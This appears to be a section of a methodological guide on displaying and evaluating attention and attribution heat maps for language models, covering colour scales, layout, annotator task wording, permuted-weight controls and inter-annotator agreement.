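Several scores can agree that a word is important and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores, integrated gradients and other methods with direct interventions on features inside a model. The methods' agreement with one another did not predict their agreement with the interventions. The study tested internal features, not words, but the same caution is reasonable for words because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. It is safer to choose one score that fits the annotator's question and check it by removing words from a sample of the items.

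| The annotator's question | Suitable score | Access needed | Work for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the model still give this answer without this word or sentence? | Direct removal | Answer probabilities | One run per part, or 32 or more random removals |
| The same question, for thousands of answers | AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one run, after 64,000 training runs |
| How much credit does each mention of a repeated fact deserve? | Shapley values | Answer probabilities or sampled answers | Up to 2ⁿ runs for *n* parts; fewer with approximation |
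| Would a slight change in this word's vector affect the output? | Gradient | Parameters | One forward and one backward pass |
| How much does each word add compared with a blank text? | Integrated gradients | Parameters | About 20 forward and backward passes |
| What did one head add to the output at this step? | Norm-weighted attention | Internal vectors | Less than one run |
| Do a closed model's answers change if this word changes slightly? | Neighbour replacement | Text of the answers | Often thousands of answers |
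| Which parts of the prompt led to the answer through the written reasoning? | Attribution graph | Depends on the underlying score | The underlying score for every written sentence |
| Which words of the answer carry its meaning? | MARS importance *u* | Text of the question and answer | One run of a small second model |
| Did the answer come from the passage or from memory? | None of these; change the fact in the passage | Text of the answers | One or more runs |

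## Displaying the weights so that people read them correctly

Annotators can misread a score even if it passes every removal test. Some misreadings come from the layout or the colour scale, which researchers can fix by redesigning the screen. Others come from annotators' ideas about which words should matter, and these are harder to remove.

### Placing the question, answer and context

The interface by Rücklé and Gurevych shows the question above the ranked answers. Some of the models also compute weights for the question's words, and these weights differ from answer to answer. The interface therefore shades the question only while the user hovers over an answer, making it clear which answer the shading belongs to.

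This layout still doesn't show which question word goes with which answer word. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2020) compare three common displays in *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks with Unbalanced Data Sizes*. A heat map over text is easy to read and works for long passages, but it doesn't link words between the two texts. A grid with a row for each question word and a column for each passage word does link them, but a 10-word question and a 400-word passage need 4,000 cells. A flow map draws lines between related words, but the lines soon overlap.

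Their own design keeps the question and passage as ordinary text and adds a narrow row of coloured rectangles, one for each passage word. Each rectangle's colour shows the largest weight between its word and any question word. When a weight exceeds 0.5, a line joins the two words. In the bridge example, an orange line would join "bridge" in the question to "bridge" in the passage, because the words match exactly, and a grey line might join "When" to "1932". Hovering over "When" hides all the other lines.

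The display also underlines the reference answer in the passage in black, correct predictions in green and wrong ones in red. This helps researchers look for errors, but it shows people rating the weights whether the model was right, which could easily affect their ratings. Some people also can't tell red from green. The New Zealand Government's *Do not rely on colour alone* recommends conveying the same information in another way, such as text or a pattern.

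Dong and colleagues had 61 students rate the four displays from 1 to 5. Their design scored 3.9 for readability, against 3.4 for the flow map and 2.7 for the heat map. It scored 4.1 for helping people find the relevant words, against 3.3 for the grid and 2.3 for the heat map. The published averages and test statistics fit 69 raters better than 61, but this hardly affects the comparison. Dong and colleagues also asked how well the visual cues matched the model's judgement. The students had no way to know that, so their answers can only measure plausibility.

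Marking the answer in a passage with coloured backgrounds adds a second kind of highlighting. Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) tested nine kinds with crowdworkers in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*. Larger type stood out most, and some pairs of techniques interfered with each other. Larger type is a poor choice here because it would draw attention to the answer whatever its weight. A thin outline is probably safer, but researchers should check that people can still read the shade inside it.

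### Colour scales for attention and for signed scores

ColorBrewer, a guide to colour schemes for maps, distinguishes two kinds of scale for ordered numbers. A sequential scale runs from light for low values to dark for high ones. A diverging scale has a light middle and two contrasting dark ends, and it works best when the middle value is meaningful. Attention weights are never negative, so they need a sequential scale. Removal scores suit a diverging scale centred on zero, because they can be negative and a score of zero means that deleting the word changed nothing.

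Suppose the passage reads "The bridge, damaged in 1947, opened in 1932". Deleting "1932" gives a score of 2.89, and deleting "1947" gives −0.04 because the model becomes slightly more certain of its answer. With white at zero, "1932" is dark orange and "1947" is faintly blue. If the software puts white halfway between the lowest and highest scores, at about 1.4, a word with a score of zero turns almost as blue as "1947". If it keeps white at zero but scales each side separately, "1947" gets the darkest blue for an effect of 0.04. The color scale therefore needs white at zero and the same range on both sides.

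*iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of scale in a tool for engineers who train models to grade summaries of textbook passages. One view shows attention weights on a scale from transparent to purple. Another deletes or replaces parts of a summary, has the model grade it again, and underlines each part in red if the grade fell or blue if it rose. The user can switch the second view to purple to show the size of the change without its direction. A legend explains the colours, and hovering shows the exact value.

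iScore's attention view marks weights of exactly zero in bright red and leaves tokens unmarked if the selected token can't attend to them. Separating "zero" from "not available" is useful, but bright red is a risky choice. *Mapping color to meaning in colormap data visualizations* (Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues, 2019) found that people expect darker and more opaque colours to stand for larger quantities. *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias* (Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss, 2026) found the same expectation for more saturated colours, which a bright red zero contradicts. iScore also uses red to show a lower grade in its other view and to outline the selected token, so the colour has three meanings.

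Readers expect both darker and more opaque colors to mean higher weights, and whether these expectations agree depends on the page background. On a white page, a more opaque purple is also darker, so they agree. On a dark page, the words with the lowest weights look darkest because they blend into the background, and Schloss and colleagues found that the expectations then conflict. An annotation tool should probably not offer a dark mode for heat maps, or should at least record who used it.

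Strong colours can also make the words hard to read. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* sets a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Black text passes on pure red, at about 5.3 to 1, but fails on the standard web purple, at about 2.2 to 1, so a purple scale for backgrounds has to stop at a lighter shade. iScore avoids the problem by colouring underlines. A display that shows weights through the brightness of the text has the narrowest range, because on a white page all weights have to fit between black and the palest permitted grey, which is at about 46 per cent brightness.

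### Scaling within an item or across items

A program also has to decide which weight gets full colour. Dividing by the largest weight in each text makes the darkest word equally dark everywhere. Rücklé and Gurevych use a more elaborate rule with the same property. For a word with weight $w_i$, the opacity of the highlight is

$$o_i = \begin{cases} s\cdot\dfrac{w_i-\bar w}{a} & \text{if } w_i \ge \bar w + a\,t\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad a=\min(\sigma,\; w_{\max}-\bar w)$$

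where $\bar w$ is the average weight in the text, σ is the standard deviation and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The user sets the sensitivity *s* and the threshold *t* with controls above the text.

In the first bridge table, the average weight is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.224. With *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, "1932" gets full colour, "opened" gets 13 per cent and the other three words get none. Raising *s* to 3 brings "opened" to 40 per cent, and raising *t* to 0.5 removes its colour. These controls help a researcher explore a model, but a study needs the same settings for every annotator, because annotators with different settings would be rating different maps.

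The rule also hides how uneven the weights are. If the five words had weights of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21, the last word would get full colour at the first setting, as "1932" does with 0.624. Anyone who sees both maps will think the weight is equally concentrated on one word in each.

A common scale for all items avoids this. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) scored the words in a set of Wikipedia sentences with SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, and divided every score by 0.405, the largest in the set. A sentence whose highest score is 0.05 then reaches only 12 per cent of full colour, so the reader can see that no single word mattered much. But one extreme score can make all the other items pale. Scaling each item separately is reasonable when annotators only have to pick the most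 important word in a text. When they rate words from 1 to 7 across many texts, the same colour has to represent the same score in every text.

The legend should be especially clear about low scores. Schuff and colleagues found that crowdworkers treated very pale words and apparently uncoloured ones as different categories, although their scores differed only slightly. One worker wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". A legend should show the palest shade beside its score and indicate whether white means a score near zero or a token that the program left out.

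### Long passages

A word-by-word heat map of a 2,000-token passage is too large to take in at once. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that adds up token scores by word, sentence, line or paragraph. The user clicks on part of the model's output, and the tool shades each preceding segment by its gradient score. In one case, a model recommended quiche to someone who couldn't eat eggs. The shading led the developer to a worked example in the prompt that recommended onion soup to someone who disliked onions.

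Adding up scores favours long segments. A 25-word sentence with a score of 0.01 on each word totals 0.25. "It opened in 1932", with 0.20 on the year and 0.01 on each other word, totals 0.23 and looks paler. The long sentence also covers more of the screen, which makes it look even more important. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look more important than their scores imply, but consider this a minor issue because short words and punctuation marks rarely scored highly in their examples. But the problem arises exactly when a short word does score highly. Their tool can also put each token in its own box, which is more precise but harder to read.

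*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the segments themselves. In its example, a customer won't eat raw meat, and a model correctly advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences point to the two relevant ones. The user then separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest, and the new scores show that these phrases accounted for much of the effect.

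Beside the colours, the tool plots how far the answer's probability moves from the original as the highest-scoring segments are deleted one by one. The horizontal axis counts deleted words rather than segments, so that a map with a few huge segments doesn't look better than it is. In the restaurant example, the faithfulness measure from this test rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the finer segments. Showing the curve is a good safeguard, since people who choose their own segments may stop once the map agrees with what they expected. In 64 per cent of comparisons with two automatic methods, four machine-learning practitioners preferred the maps that people had made with the tool. The sample is small, and the preference is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

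iScore handles texts of up to 4,096 tokens by showing the weights from one selected token at a time. Its models have 12 layers of 12 heads, and a token can attend to 256 others around it, so a text of only 700 tokens already has about 26 million weights. The tool draws two grids, one with a column per layer and one with a column per head, to show where the selected token's weights are large. Below them is a strip with one thin line per token, and then the text itself with coloured underlines. The user moves a slider to select another token.

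One engineer who did this saw the large weights follow the selected token through the text, and realised that only one special token could attend to everything. He let every token in the summary do so and retrained the model, which then explained 82 per cent of the variation in expert grades, up from 79. The display was reliable for this purpose because it showed a setting of the model and didn't have to explain any particular grade. All three engineers who tried the tool still found the view with altered summaries the most useful for building trust. One of them couldn't tell which differences in attention stood out from the noise. The three had helped to design iScore, so a fresh group might have found it harder to use.

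Another approach is to explain the heat map in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that gives a second model an image of the heat map and a rule-based list of the most influential input tokens and the most affected output tokens. The second model then writes an explanation. This may help beginners, but an annotator who reads it no longer interprets the colours independently. The rule-based list on its own would be safer in a study.

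### How laypeople read the colours

Schuff and colleagues collected 7,500 ratings from their 50 crowdworkers. Because they had chosen the colours at random, no word had a correct rating. They fitted a statistical model with a separate curve for each possible influence, and allowed for differences between workers and between sentences. Colour intensity had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the map as intended, but other factors also shifted the ratings.

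Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger patch of colour behind them, and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, as did words that ranked low within their sentence, even when their colour stayed the same. Workers apparently compared the shades within a sentence, and one explained a rating of 3 by saying that the word seemed the third darkest. This somewhat weakens the case for a common scale, since people partly rescale the colours for themselves.

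Workers gave strongly positive and strongly negative words higher ratings than neutral words with the same colour. They believed the model was judging whether reviews were positive, and their own view of which words reveal that seems to have influenced their ratings. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why it would be important. Ratings also rose over the 150 sentences, perhaps because workers held back the high numbers at first.

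The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of words in a supposed fact-checking task. A third study used another 150 English review sentences and 60 new crowdworkers, with colours from integrated gradients instead of random numbers. Jacovi and colleagues tested most of the same factors on Wikipedia sentences. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect with ordinary heat maps. A dash means the study did not report that factor.

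| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of viewing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | – | No | – |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
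| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |

Only word length had an effect in all four, and Jacovi and colleagues found this effect again with SHAP scores. The other entries are less certain, because a missing effect may only mean that a study had too few ratings to detect it. Effects can also differ in shape. In German, ratings stopped rising with word length at about 15 letters and didn't fall afterwards, and the effect of viewing order levelled off about halfway through.

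### Bar charts and corrected colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies. One replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar for each word. The bars have a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and their own area, so a word's length doesn't change the size of its bar. The effect of word length disappeared almost completely. Ratings were lower overall than with the ordinary heat map, but without correct ratings to compare them with, we can't tell whether this is an improvement.

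The other remedy adjusted the colours. Using a statistical model based on the first study, the researchers could predict how important a word would look given its colour, its length and the sentence around it. A program then darkened words that people were likely to underrate and lightened those they were likely to overrate, in repeated small steps. For "I remain unhappy", the model predicted that this would remove 84 per cent of the distortion.

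The correction worked much less well when real people rated the maps. Viewing order no longer had a visible effect, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but its effect on the ordinary heat map wasn't statistically significant in that study either, so there may have been little to correct. Word length still distorted the ratings about as strongly, though in a different way. The correction also makes the legend unreliable, because two words with the same score can now have different colours. Neither the correction nor the bars removed most of the other effects, including the effect of a word's rank in its sentence, which the researchers had expected the bars' fixed ends to remove.

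### The colour of the word next door

Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of a neighbouring word affects how important a word looks. In their example, a company has its headquarters "in New York since its IPO", and the annotator rates "York". They wanted to know whether a dark "New" makes "York" look more important, and whether a dark "since" does the same. Each of the 100 participants rated one word in each of 150 sentences. The colours were random for 64 of them and showed SHAP scores for the other 36.

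The effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. The researchers counted two words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. With random colours, people's ratings of a word of medium intensity shifted towards the colour of its left neighbour if the two formed a phrase, so a dark "New" raised the rating of "York". Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark "since" would make "York" look less important by contrast. A right neighbour within the phrase had no significant effect.

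Neighbouring words also affected ratings when the colours showed SHAP scores, but in a different pattern. A right neighbour within the phrase now pulled ratings of pale words towards its own colour and pushed ratings of medium words away from it. The researchers suggest that the pattern changed because SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, while random colours don't. They explain the two effects using psychology, where attention to a whole tends to draw judgements together and attention to details tends to push them apart. This explanation fits the results for random colours reasonably well, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

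The effect of neighbouring words can change direction with the scoring method, so a fixed correction would be unwise. Giving "New York" one colour and one score avoids the effect within the name, although Jacovi and colleagues did not test this. It also hides which word mattered, so the two words need separate scores and colours if the annotator needs to know whether the model distinguished New York from New Jersey.

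### Physicians and four displays

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues studied people doing a real task rather than crowdworkers rating random colours. Five medical experts each sorted 200 abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The model, XLNet, gave a probability for its predicted label. Each abstract appeared either as plain text or with attention weights shown by background colour, text brightness or a horizontal bar below each word. The weights came from the last layer, averaged over all heads.

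After each abstract, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been. The table gives the average ratings of the highlighted words for the displays that differed significantly.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
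| Non-randomised trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

All of these ratings are below the middle of the scale. Experts rated the model's probability above 4 on average for every type of article, whichever display they saw. The probability may have been easier to use, especially as the model was right about 97 per cent of the time in a separate test. Its higher ratings don't make it a better explanation, since it gives no reasons.

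The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Lower scores are better except for performance, where Carvallo and colleagues treat higher scores as better.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
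| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour did best on four of the six measures, but the experts felt least frustrated and rated their own performance highest with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this may be because the experts were used to plain abstracts.

These differences are weak evidence because there were only five participants. The standard deviations in the workload table range from 11 to 31 points. If each expert gave one answer per display, the average of 37.2 has a standard error of about 12, more than the 9-point gap to plain text. There are more helpfulness ratings, covering 1,000 abstracts, but they still reflect only five people's tastes. The analysis compares article types and displays, and is described without any mention of an adjustment for individual participants like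 the one Schuff and colleagues made. One person who disliked bars could have noticeably lowered the average for bars.

The low ratings also don't show whether the problem was the display or the weights. Attention averaged over the heads in the last layer is often a poor guide to what a model relied on, so the experts may have been right to find the highlighted words unhelpful. Repeating the study on the same abstracts with removal scores would help separate the two explanations.

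### Bars or background colour

Visualisation researchers usually recommend bars for exact comparisons, because people judge lengths more accurately than shades. The crowdworkers' results support this advice, but the physicians found bars the least helpful display. These findings are compatible, because the crowdworker study measured whether word length distorted people's ratings, while the physician study measured perceived helpfulness, and people can easily prefer a display that slightly misleads them.

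The displays also differed. The crowdworkers saw upright bars with a fixed top and bottom, next to sentences of at most about 11 tokens, while the physicians saw horizontal bars under the words of a whole abstract, which can have a few hundred words. So many bars make the text harder to read, and a horizontal bar has no obvious maximum to compare it with. If its maximum length also depends on the width of the word above, word length again affects how people read the bar. Neither study measured both accuracy and helpfulness with the same people, so it isn't clear how physicians would do with upright bars for a single sentence.

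When annotators rate the importance of individual words, reading the weights accurately should matter more than which display they prefer, so upright bars are better, at least for short texts. When they have to read a whole passage and find the relevant part, background colour is more practical, and the bias from word length is tolerable if they can check the numbers.

### Reasonable defaults

For the bridge item, the screen would show the question and the model's answer first, then the passage as running text across the full width. The reader would then know which output the colours relate to before seeing them. The screen would show whether the answer is correct only if judging errors is part of the task.

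The page would be white and the text black. Attention weights would be shown in a single colour, kept light enough that the words remain easy to read. Removal scores would use two colours that red-green colour-blind people can distinguish, such as orange and blue, with white at zero and equal steps on both sides. All items in the study would share one scale. If a few extreme scores would make everything else pale, the researchers can set the maximum slightly lower and mark words that score above it with a small symbol explained in the legend.

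The legend would name the score, show about five shades with their numbers, and use a pattern instead of a colour for tokens that the program left out. Hovering over or tapping a word would show its exact value. A button could show the scores for the selected sentence as vertical bars, so that annotators can read them more accurately when rating a word and the passage stays readable the rest of the time.

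Long passages would first appear with one colour per sentence, and annotators could expand a sentence to see its words coloured separately. The legend has to show whether a sentence's score is a sum or an average. Names like "New York" would be coloured as one unit unless the study is about their parts, and the researchers would settle the grouping before anyone sees the colours. The sliders for sensitivity and threshold belong in the researchers' version of the tool.

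These choices should remove most of the avoidable misreadings, but nobody has tested the whole combination. Neither bars nor corrected colours stopped people from judging a word by its rank in the sentence, and neither addresses annotators' own opinions about which words matter. Researchers have to address both influences when they write the instructions and choose the items.

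## Setting the annotators' task and its controls

An annotator who rates "1932" a 7 for importance may mean that the word answers the question, that it has the darkest colour on the screen, or that a sensible model would have used it. The rating is the same in each case, so researchers have to specify in the task wording what it means. In most studies, annotators answer one of four questions.

| Question | Wording for the bridge item | What the answers are evidence for | What could prove an answer wrong |
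|---|---|---|---|
| Which words matter to you? | "Mark the words you need to answer the question." | How people solve the task | Nothing, though other people may disagree |
| Which words does the display say matter? | "According to the colours, how important was '1932'?" | How well people read the display | The score behind the colour |
| Do the marked words make sense as reasons? | "Are the three darkest words relevant to the model's answer?" | Plausibility | Nothing, though other people may disagree |
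| What will the model do if this word changes? | "What will the model answer if the passage says 1947?" | Whether the map gives people correct expectations about the model | The model's answer to the changed passage |

### What each answer can show

*How to Annotate* is an instruction page for people who mark facts in arithmetic problems. The screen highlights candidate facts, such as a bakery's output of 120 cupcakes per hour, and the annotator accepts those "needed to solve the problem" and rejects the rest. The results show which facts the problem requires, not how a model uses them.

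Schuff and colleagues asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?" The loose wording suited them because they were looking for influences on the ratings other than colour. In a study that needs annotators to read the display accurately, "according to the colours" is safer than "do you think", which encourages them to give their own opinion.

Asking whether the marked words make sense measures only plausibility. People could do any of these three tasks perfectly with a map unrelated to the model.

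Only the prediction question has an answer that can be checked against the model's output. Suppose annotators see "1932" in dark orange and predict that the model will answer "1947" if the passage is changed to say "1947". If the model still answers "1932", the map has misled them about what the model relied on. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalizes this test and lets people reply that they cannot infer the output, which keeps blind guesses out of the results. Long answers need a looser question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which people can predict that a news summary will mention an opening ceremony, but not how it will be worded.

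A correct prediction is weak evidence by itself, because most people would expect "1947" without seeing any colours. The study therefore needs a second group that makes the same predictions without the map. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) included such a group in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They asked people to guess whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, and then to edit the review to make the model less confident. People can tell real from fake reviews only about 60 per cent of the time, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement. Seeing highlights from common methods for BERT did not improve their guesses or edits on later reviews shown without highlights.

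Even a gain over that group may come from information about the passage rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had an AI judge predict a model's answer to a new question about the same passage. When the judge also saw the reasoning that Llama had written for the original question, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the gain had little to do with Llama. A study of heat maps would detect this problem by adding a third group of annotators, who see another model's map of the same passage.

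Hong and Roth also turned importance scores into short sentences. Naming the most important token changed the judge's accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points, while naming the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. People may not use colours the way an AI judge uses text, but the result is a reason to ask annotators for predictions about whole sentences as well as single words.

An annotator may also predict wrongly because the map is unfaithful or because they misread it. Asking the same person what the colours mean helps to show which happened. Someone who reads the colours correctly and still predicts the wrong answer has probably drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading map. Researchers who only want to know whether the map is faithful don't need annotators, because they can change the words and run the model themselves.

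### The study with shuffled weights

Annotators may say that 84 per cent of maps make sense because the maps are good or because the annotators are lenient. Permuted controls help to distinguish these explanations. For each of two tasks, IMDB film reviews and bAbI questions, Vashishth and colleagues mixed 100 items with real attention weights and 100 with weights shuffled among the words. They asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. The table shows the percentage of items in each group.

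| Items | Meaningful weights, correct prediction | Meaningless, correct | Meaningful, wrong | Meaningless, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, real weights | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB, permuted | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| bAbI, real weights | 97.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| bAbI, permuted | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 |

The half points suggest that the figures average two annotators' judgements. Annotators found the real weights meaningful in 84 per cent of IMDB items and 98.5 per cent of bAbI items, compared with 12 and 22 per cent for the permuted weights (summing the columns). They weren't approving everything, so the high figures for real weights are good evidence of plausibility.

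Vashishth and colleagues ran the model with the shuffled weights rather than only shuffling the colours on the screen, so each permuted map accurately showed the weights the model had used for that prediction. In 74.5 per cent of the permuted IMDB items, annotators found the weights meaningless but the model's prediction was still correct. The model evidently didn't need sensible-looking weights to classify a review. On bAbI, however, shuffling the weights cut the share of correct predictions from 98 to 24 per cent.

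Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in question answering but not in classifying reviews. The annotators' judgements don't support the claim about question answering. The weight-altering experiments had already shown that these models need the information in the weights, so shuffling the weights would ruin the answers even if the original weights made no sense to people. The 97 per cent figure shows that the bAbI weights were plausible and the model was usually right, but not that the model answered *because of* those three words.

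One of their examples also shows that the word "relevant" can cover both helpful and misleading words. A review calls a film great and then says it is too bad that the film isn't available on home video. The three highest weights are on "great", "too" and "bad". An annotator could reasonably call all three relevant to a verdict about the film, although "bad" is about the video release and may have pushed the model towards the wrong verdict.

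Knowing whether the model was right may also have influenced the annotators. Among permuted bAbI items, they called the weights meaningful for 40 per cent of correct predictions and 16 per cent of wrong ones. A shuffle that happened to leave a large weight on the right word could explain both the correct prediction and the favourable judgement. But annotators who saw a correct answer may also have looked harder for a reason to approve the weights, and the design can't separate these explanations.

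### Making the controls hard enough

Permuted controls don't work for very short passages. If "opened" and "1932" are the relevant words in the bridge passage, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them will be among the three darkest after a shuffle, since only one of the ten possible sets of three words leaves both out. In a 60-word passage with two relevant words, the chance is about 10 per cent. Researchers can calculate this chance before the study and drop passages where it is high.

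Shuffling can also make the control too easy. It often puts the darkest colours on words like "the" and "of", and an annotator can reject such a map without thinking about the question. A harder control would shuffle the weights only among nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. If annotators still prefer the real maps, they are responding to more than the difference between content words and function words. But even with a hard control, annotators would approve an unfaithful map that looks sensible, such as one the researchers coloured by hand.

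In a study of a transformer, researchers would usually shuffle only the colours and leave the model's answer unchanged. The controls then test the annotators, and researchers can no longer learn anything about the effect of the weights from whether the answer is correct.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree often just because both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

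$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators judge 100 maps, each calls half of them meaningful, and they agree on 92. By chance they would both say "meaningful" on a quarter of the maps and both say "meaningless" on another quarter, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and

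$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.84$$

If each annotator had called 90 per cent of the maps meaningful, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 92 per cent observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.56.

Vashishth and colleagues report kappas of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI, which they describe as near-perfect agreement. Mixing real and permuted items makes such values easier to reach. Suppose two annotators each approve a random 92 per cent of the real maps and reject a random 92 per cent of the permuted ones. They agree on 85 per cent of all items, with a kappa of 0.71. On the real maps alone, their kappa is zero because they agree no more often than chance. To find out whether people agree on which real maps are better, researchers should calculate kappa for the real items separately.

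Agreement was lower when people judged single tokens in texts that made little sense to them. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts that a program had built token by token to make a model produce a particular sentence. Most of these prompts look like gibberish. The paper's four authors saw each prompt with the sentence it produced and labelled tokens as important or unimportant for producing that sentence. On a subset of 50 tokens, all four agreed in 63.3 per cent of cases and at least three agreed in 89.8 per cent.

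The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because at least three of four people labelling at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. All four would agree 12.5 per cent of the time. To compare the result with the attention study, we can calculate how often a pair of annotators agreed, which is about 80 per cent. If they used both labels equally often, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

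Rakotonirina and colleagues then checked the labels against the model. They replaced each token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens and counted how many replacements left the output unchanged. The median was 2 for tokens that people had called important and 15 for the others. This check is more informative than the agreement rate because four people can easily share a wrong idea about a model. It tests how well experts can guess what matters to a model without any display, so it is a useful baseline for studies that add one.

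### Words that people mark

Many researchers compare a model's scores with words that people have marked as reasons for an answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses several such collections, whose annotators received different instructions. For one set of film-review sentences, crowdworkers first decided whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral and then marked the words that supported their choice. The comparison used only marks from workers who had chosen the correct label. For another set, two native speakers per language saw the correct label first and then marked words that supported it. Because these annotators were given the answer, their marks may not show how they would have reached it themselves.

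Brandl and Eberle asked four open models to name the important words in each text and compared their choices with the words people had marked. For English film reviews, agreement between models and people, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For claims about climate change it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but agreement among the three people who had marked those texts was only 0.36. A model can hardly be expected to match people much better than they match each other, so studies should report both kinds of agreement.

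They chose kappa over F1, another common measure of overlap, because F1 rises with the share of words marked. Two people who each mark a random half of the words get an F1 of about 0.5, and two who each mark a random tenth get about 0.1, while kappa is about zero in both cases.

A close match with human marks can't show that a map is faithful to the model. People would mark "1932" in the bridge passage whether the model's answer came from the passage or from its training. The comparison is even more misleading when the model is wrong. If the passage is "The bridge, damaged in 1947, opened in 1932" and the model answers "1947", a faithful map might well be darkest at "1947", while people would mark "1932". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue against using human-provided labels to evaluate faithfulness, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Brandl and Eberle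 asked for film-review words only after the model had classified the sentence correctly, which avoids the mismatch but leaves out the errors that people often most want explained.

The researchers measured faithfulness separately with a removal test. When they masked up to a tenth of the text, the words that models had named affected the model at least as much as the words that people had marked. Two gradient-based methods did worse and often ranked formatting tokens highest, such as the start-of-text token. The comparison favours the named words, though, because the researchers ordered them by their measured effect on the model, while the gradient-based methods used their own rankings. Masking the named words in random order had a smaller effect.

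### Where people look

Marking words by hand is slow, so some researchers record where people look instead. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcam recordings of people searching Wikipedia passages for the answer to a question. They tested how well the time spent on each word identified the answer words that other people had marked. Their measure was the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answer word got more reading time than a randomly chosen other word. It averaged about 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German.

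Part of the weakness comes from the webcam software, whose accuracy in a controlled session with ten people averaged 54 per cent for those without glasses and 20 per cent for those with them. The method also worked less well when the answer came late in the passage, perhaps because people had looked at many other words before they found it.

Gaze was more useful for ranking explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by how well they matched gaze and again by how well they matched the marked words. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language, so gaze can sometimes be a cheap substitute for hand-marking when measuring plausibility. They also cite earlier work in which a closer match with gaze did not necessarily mean greater faithfulness.

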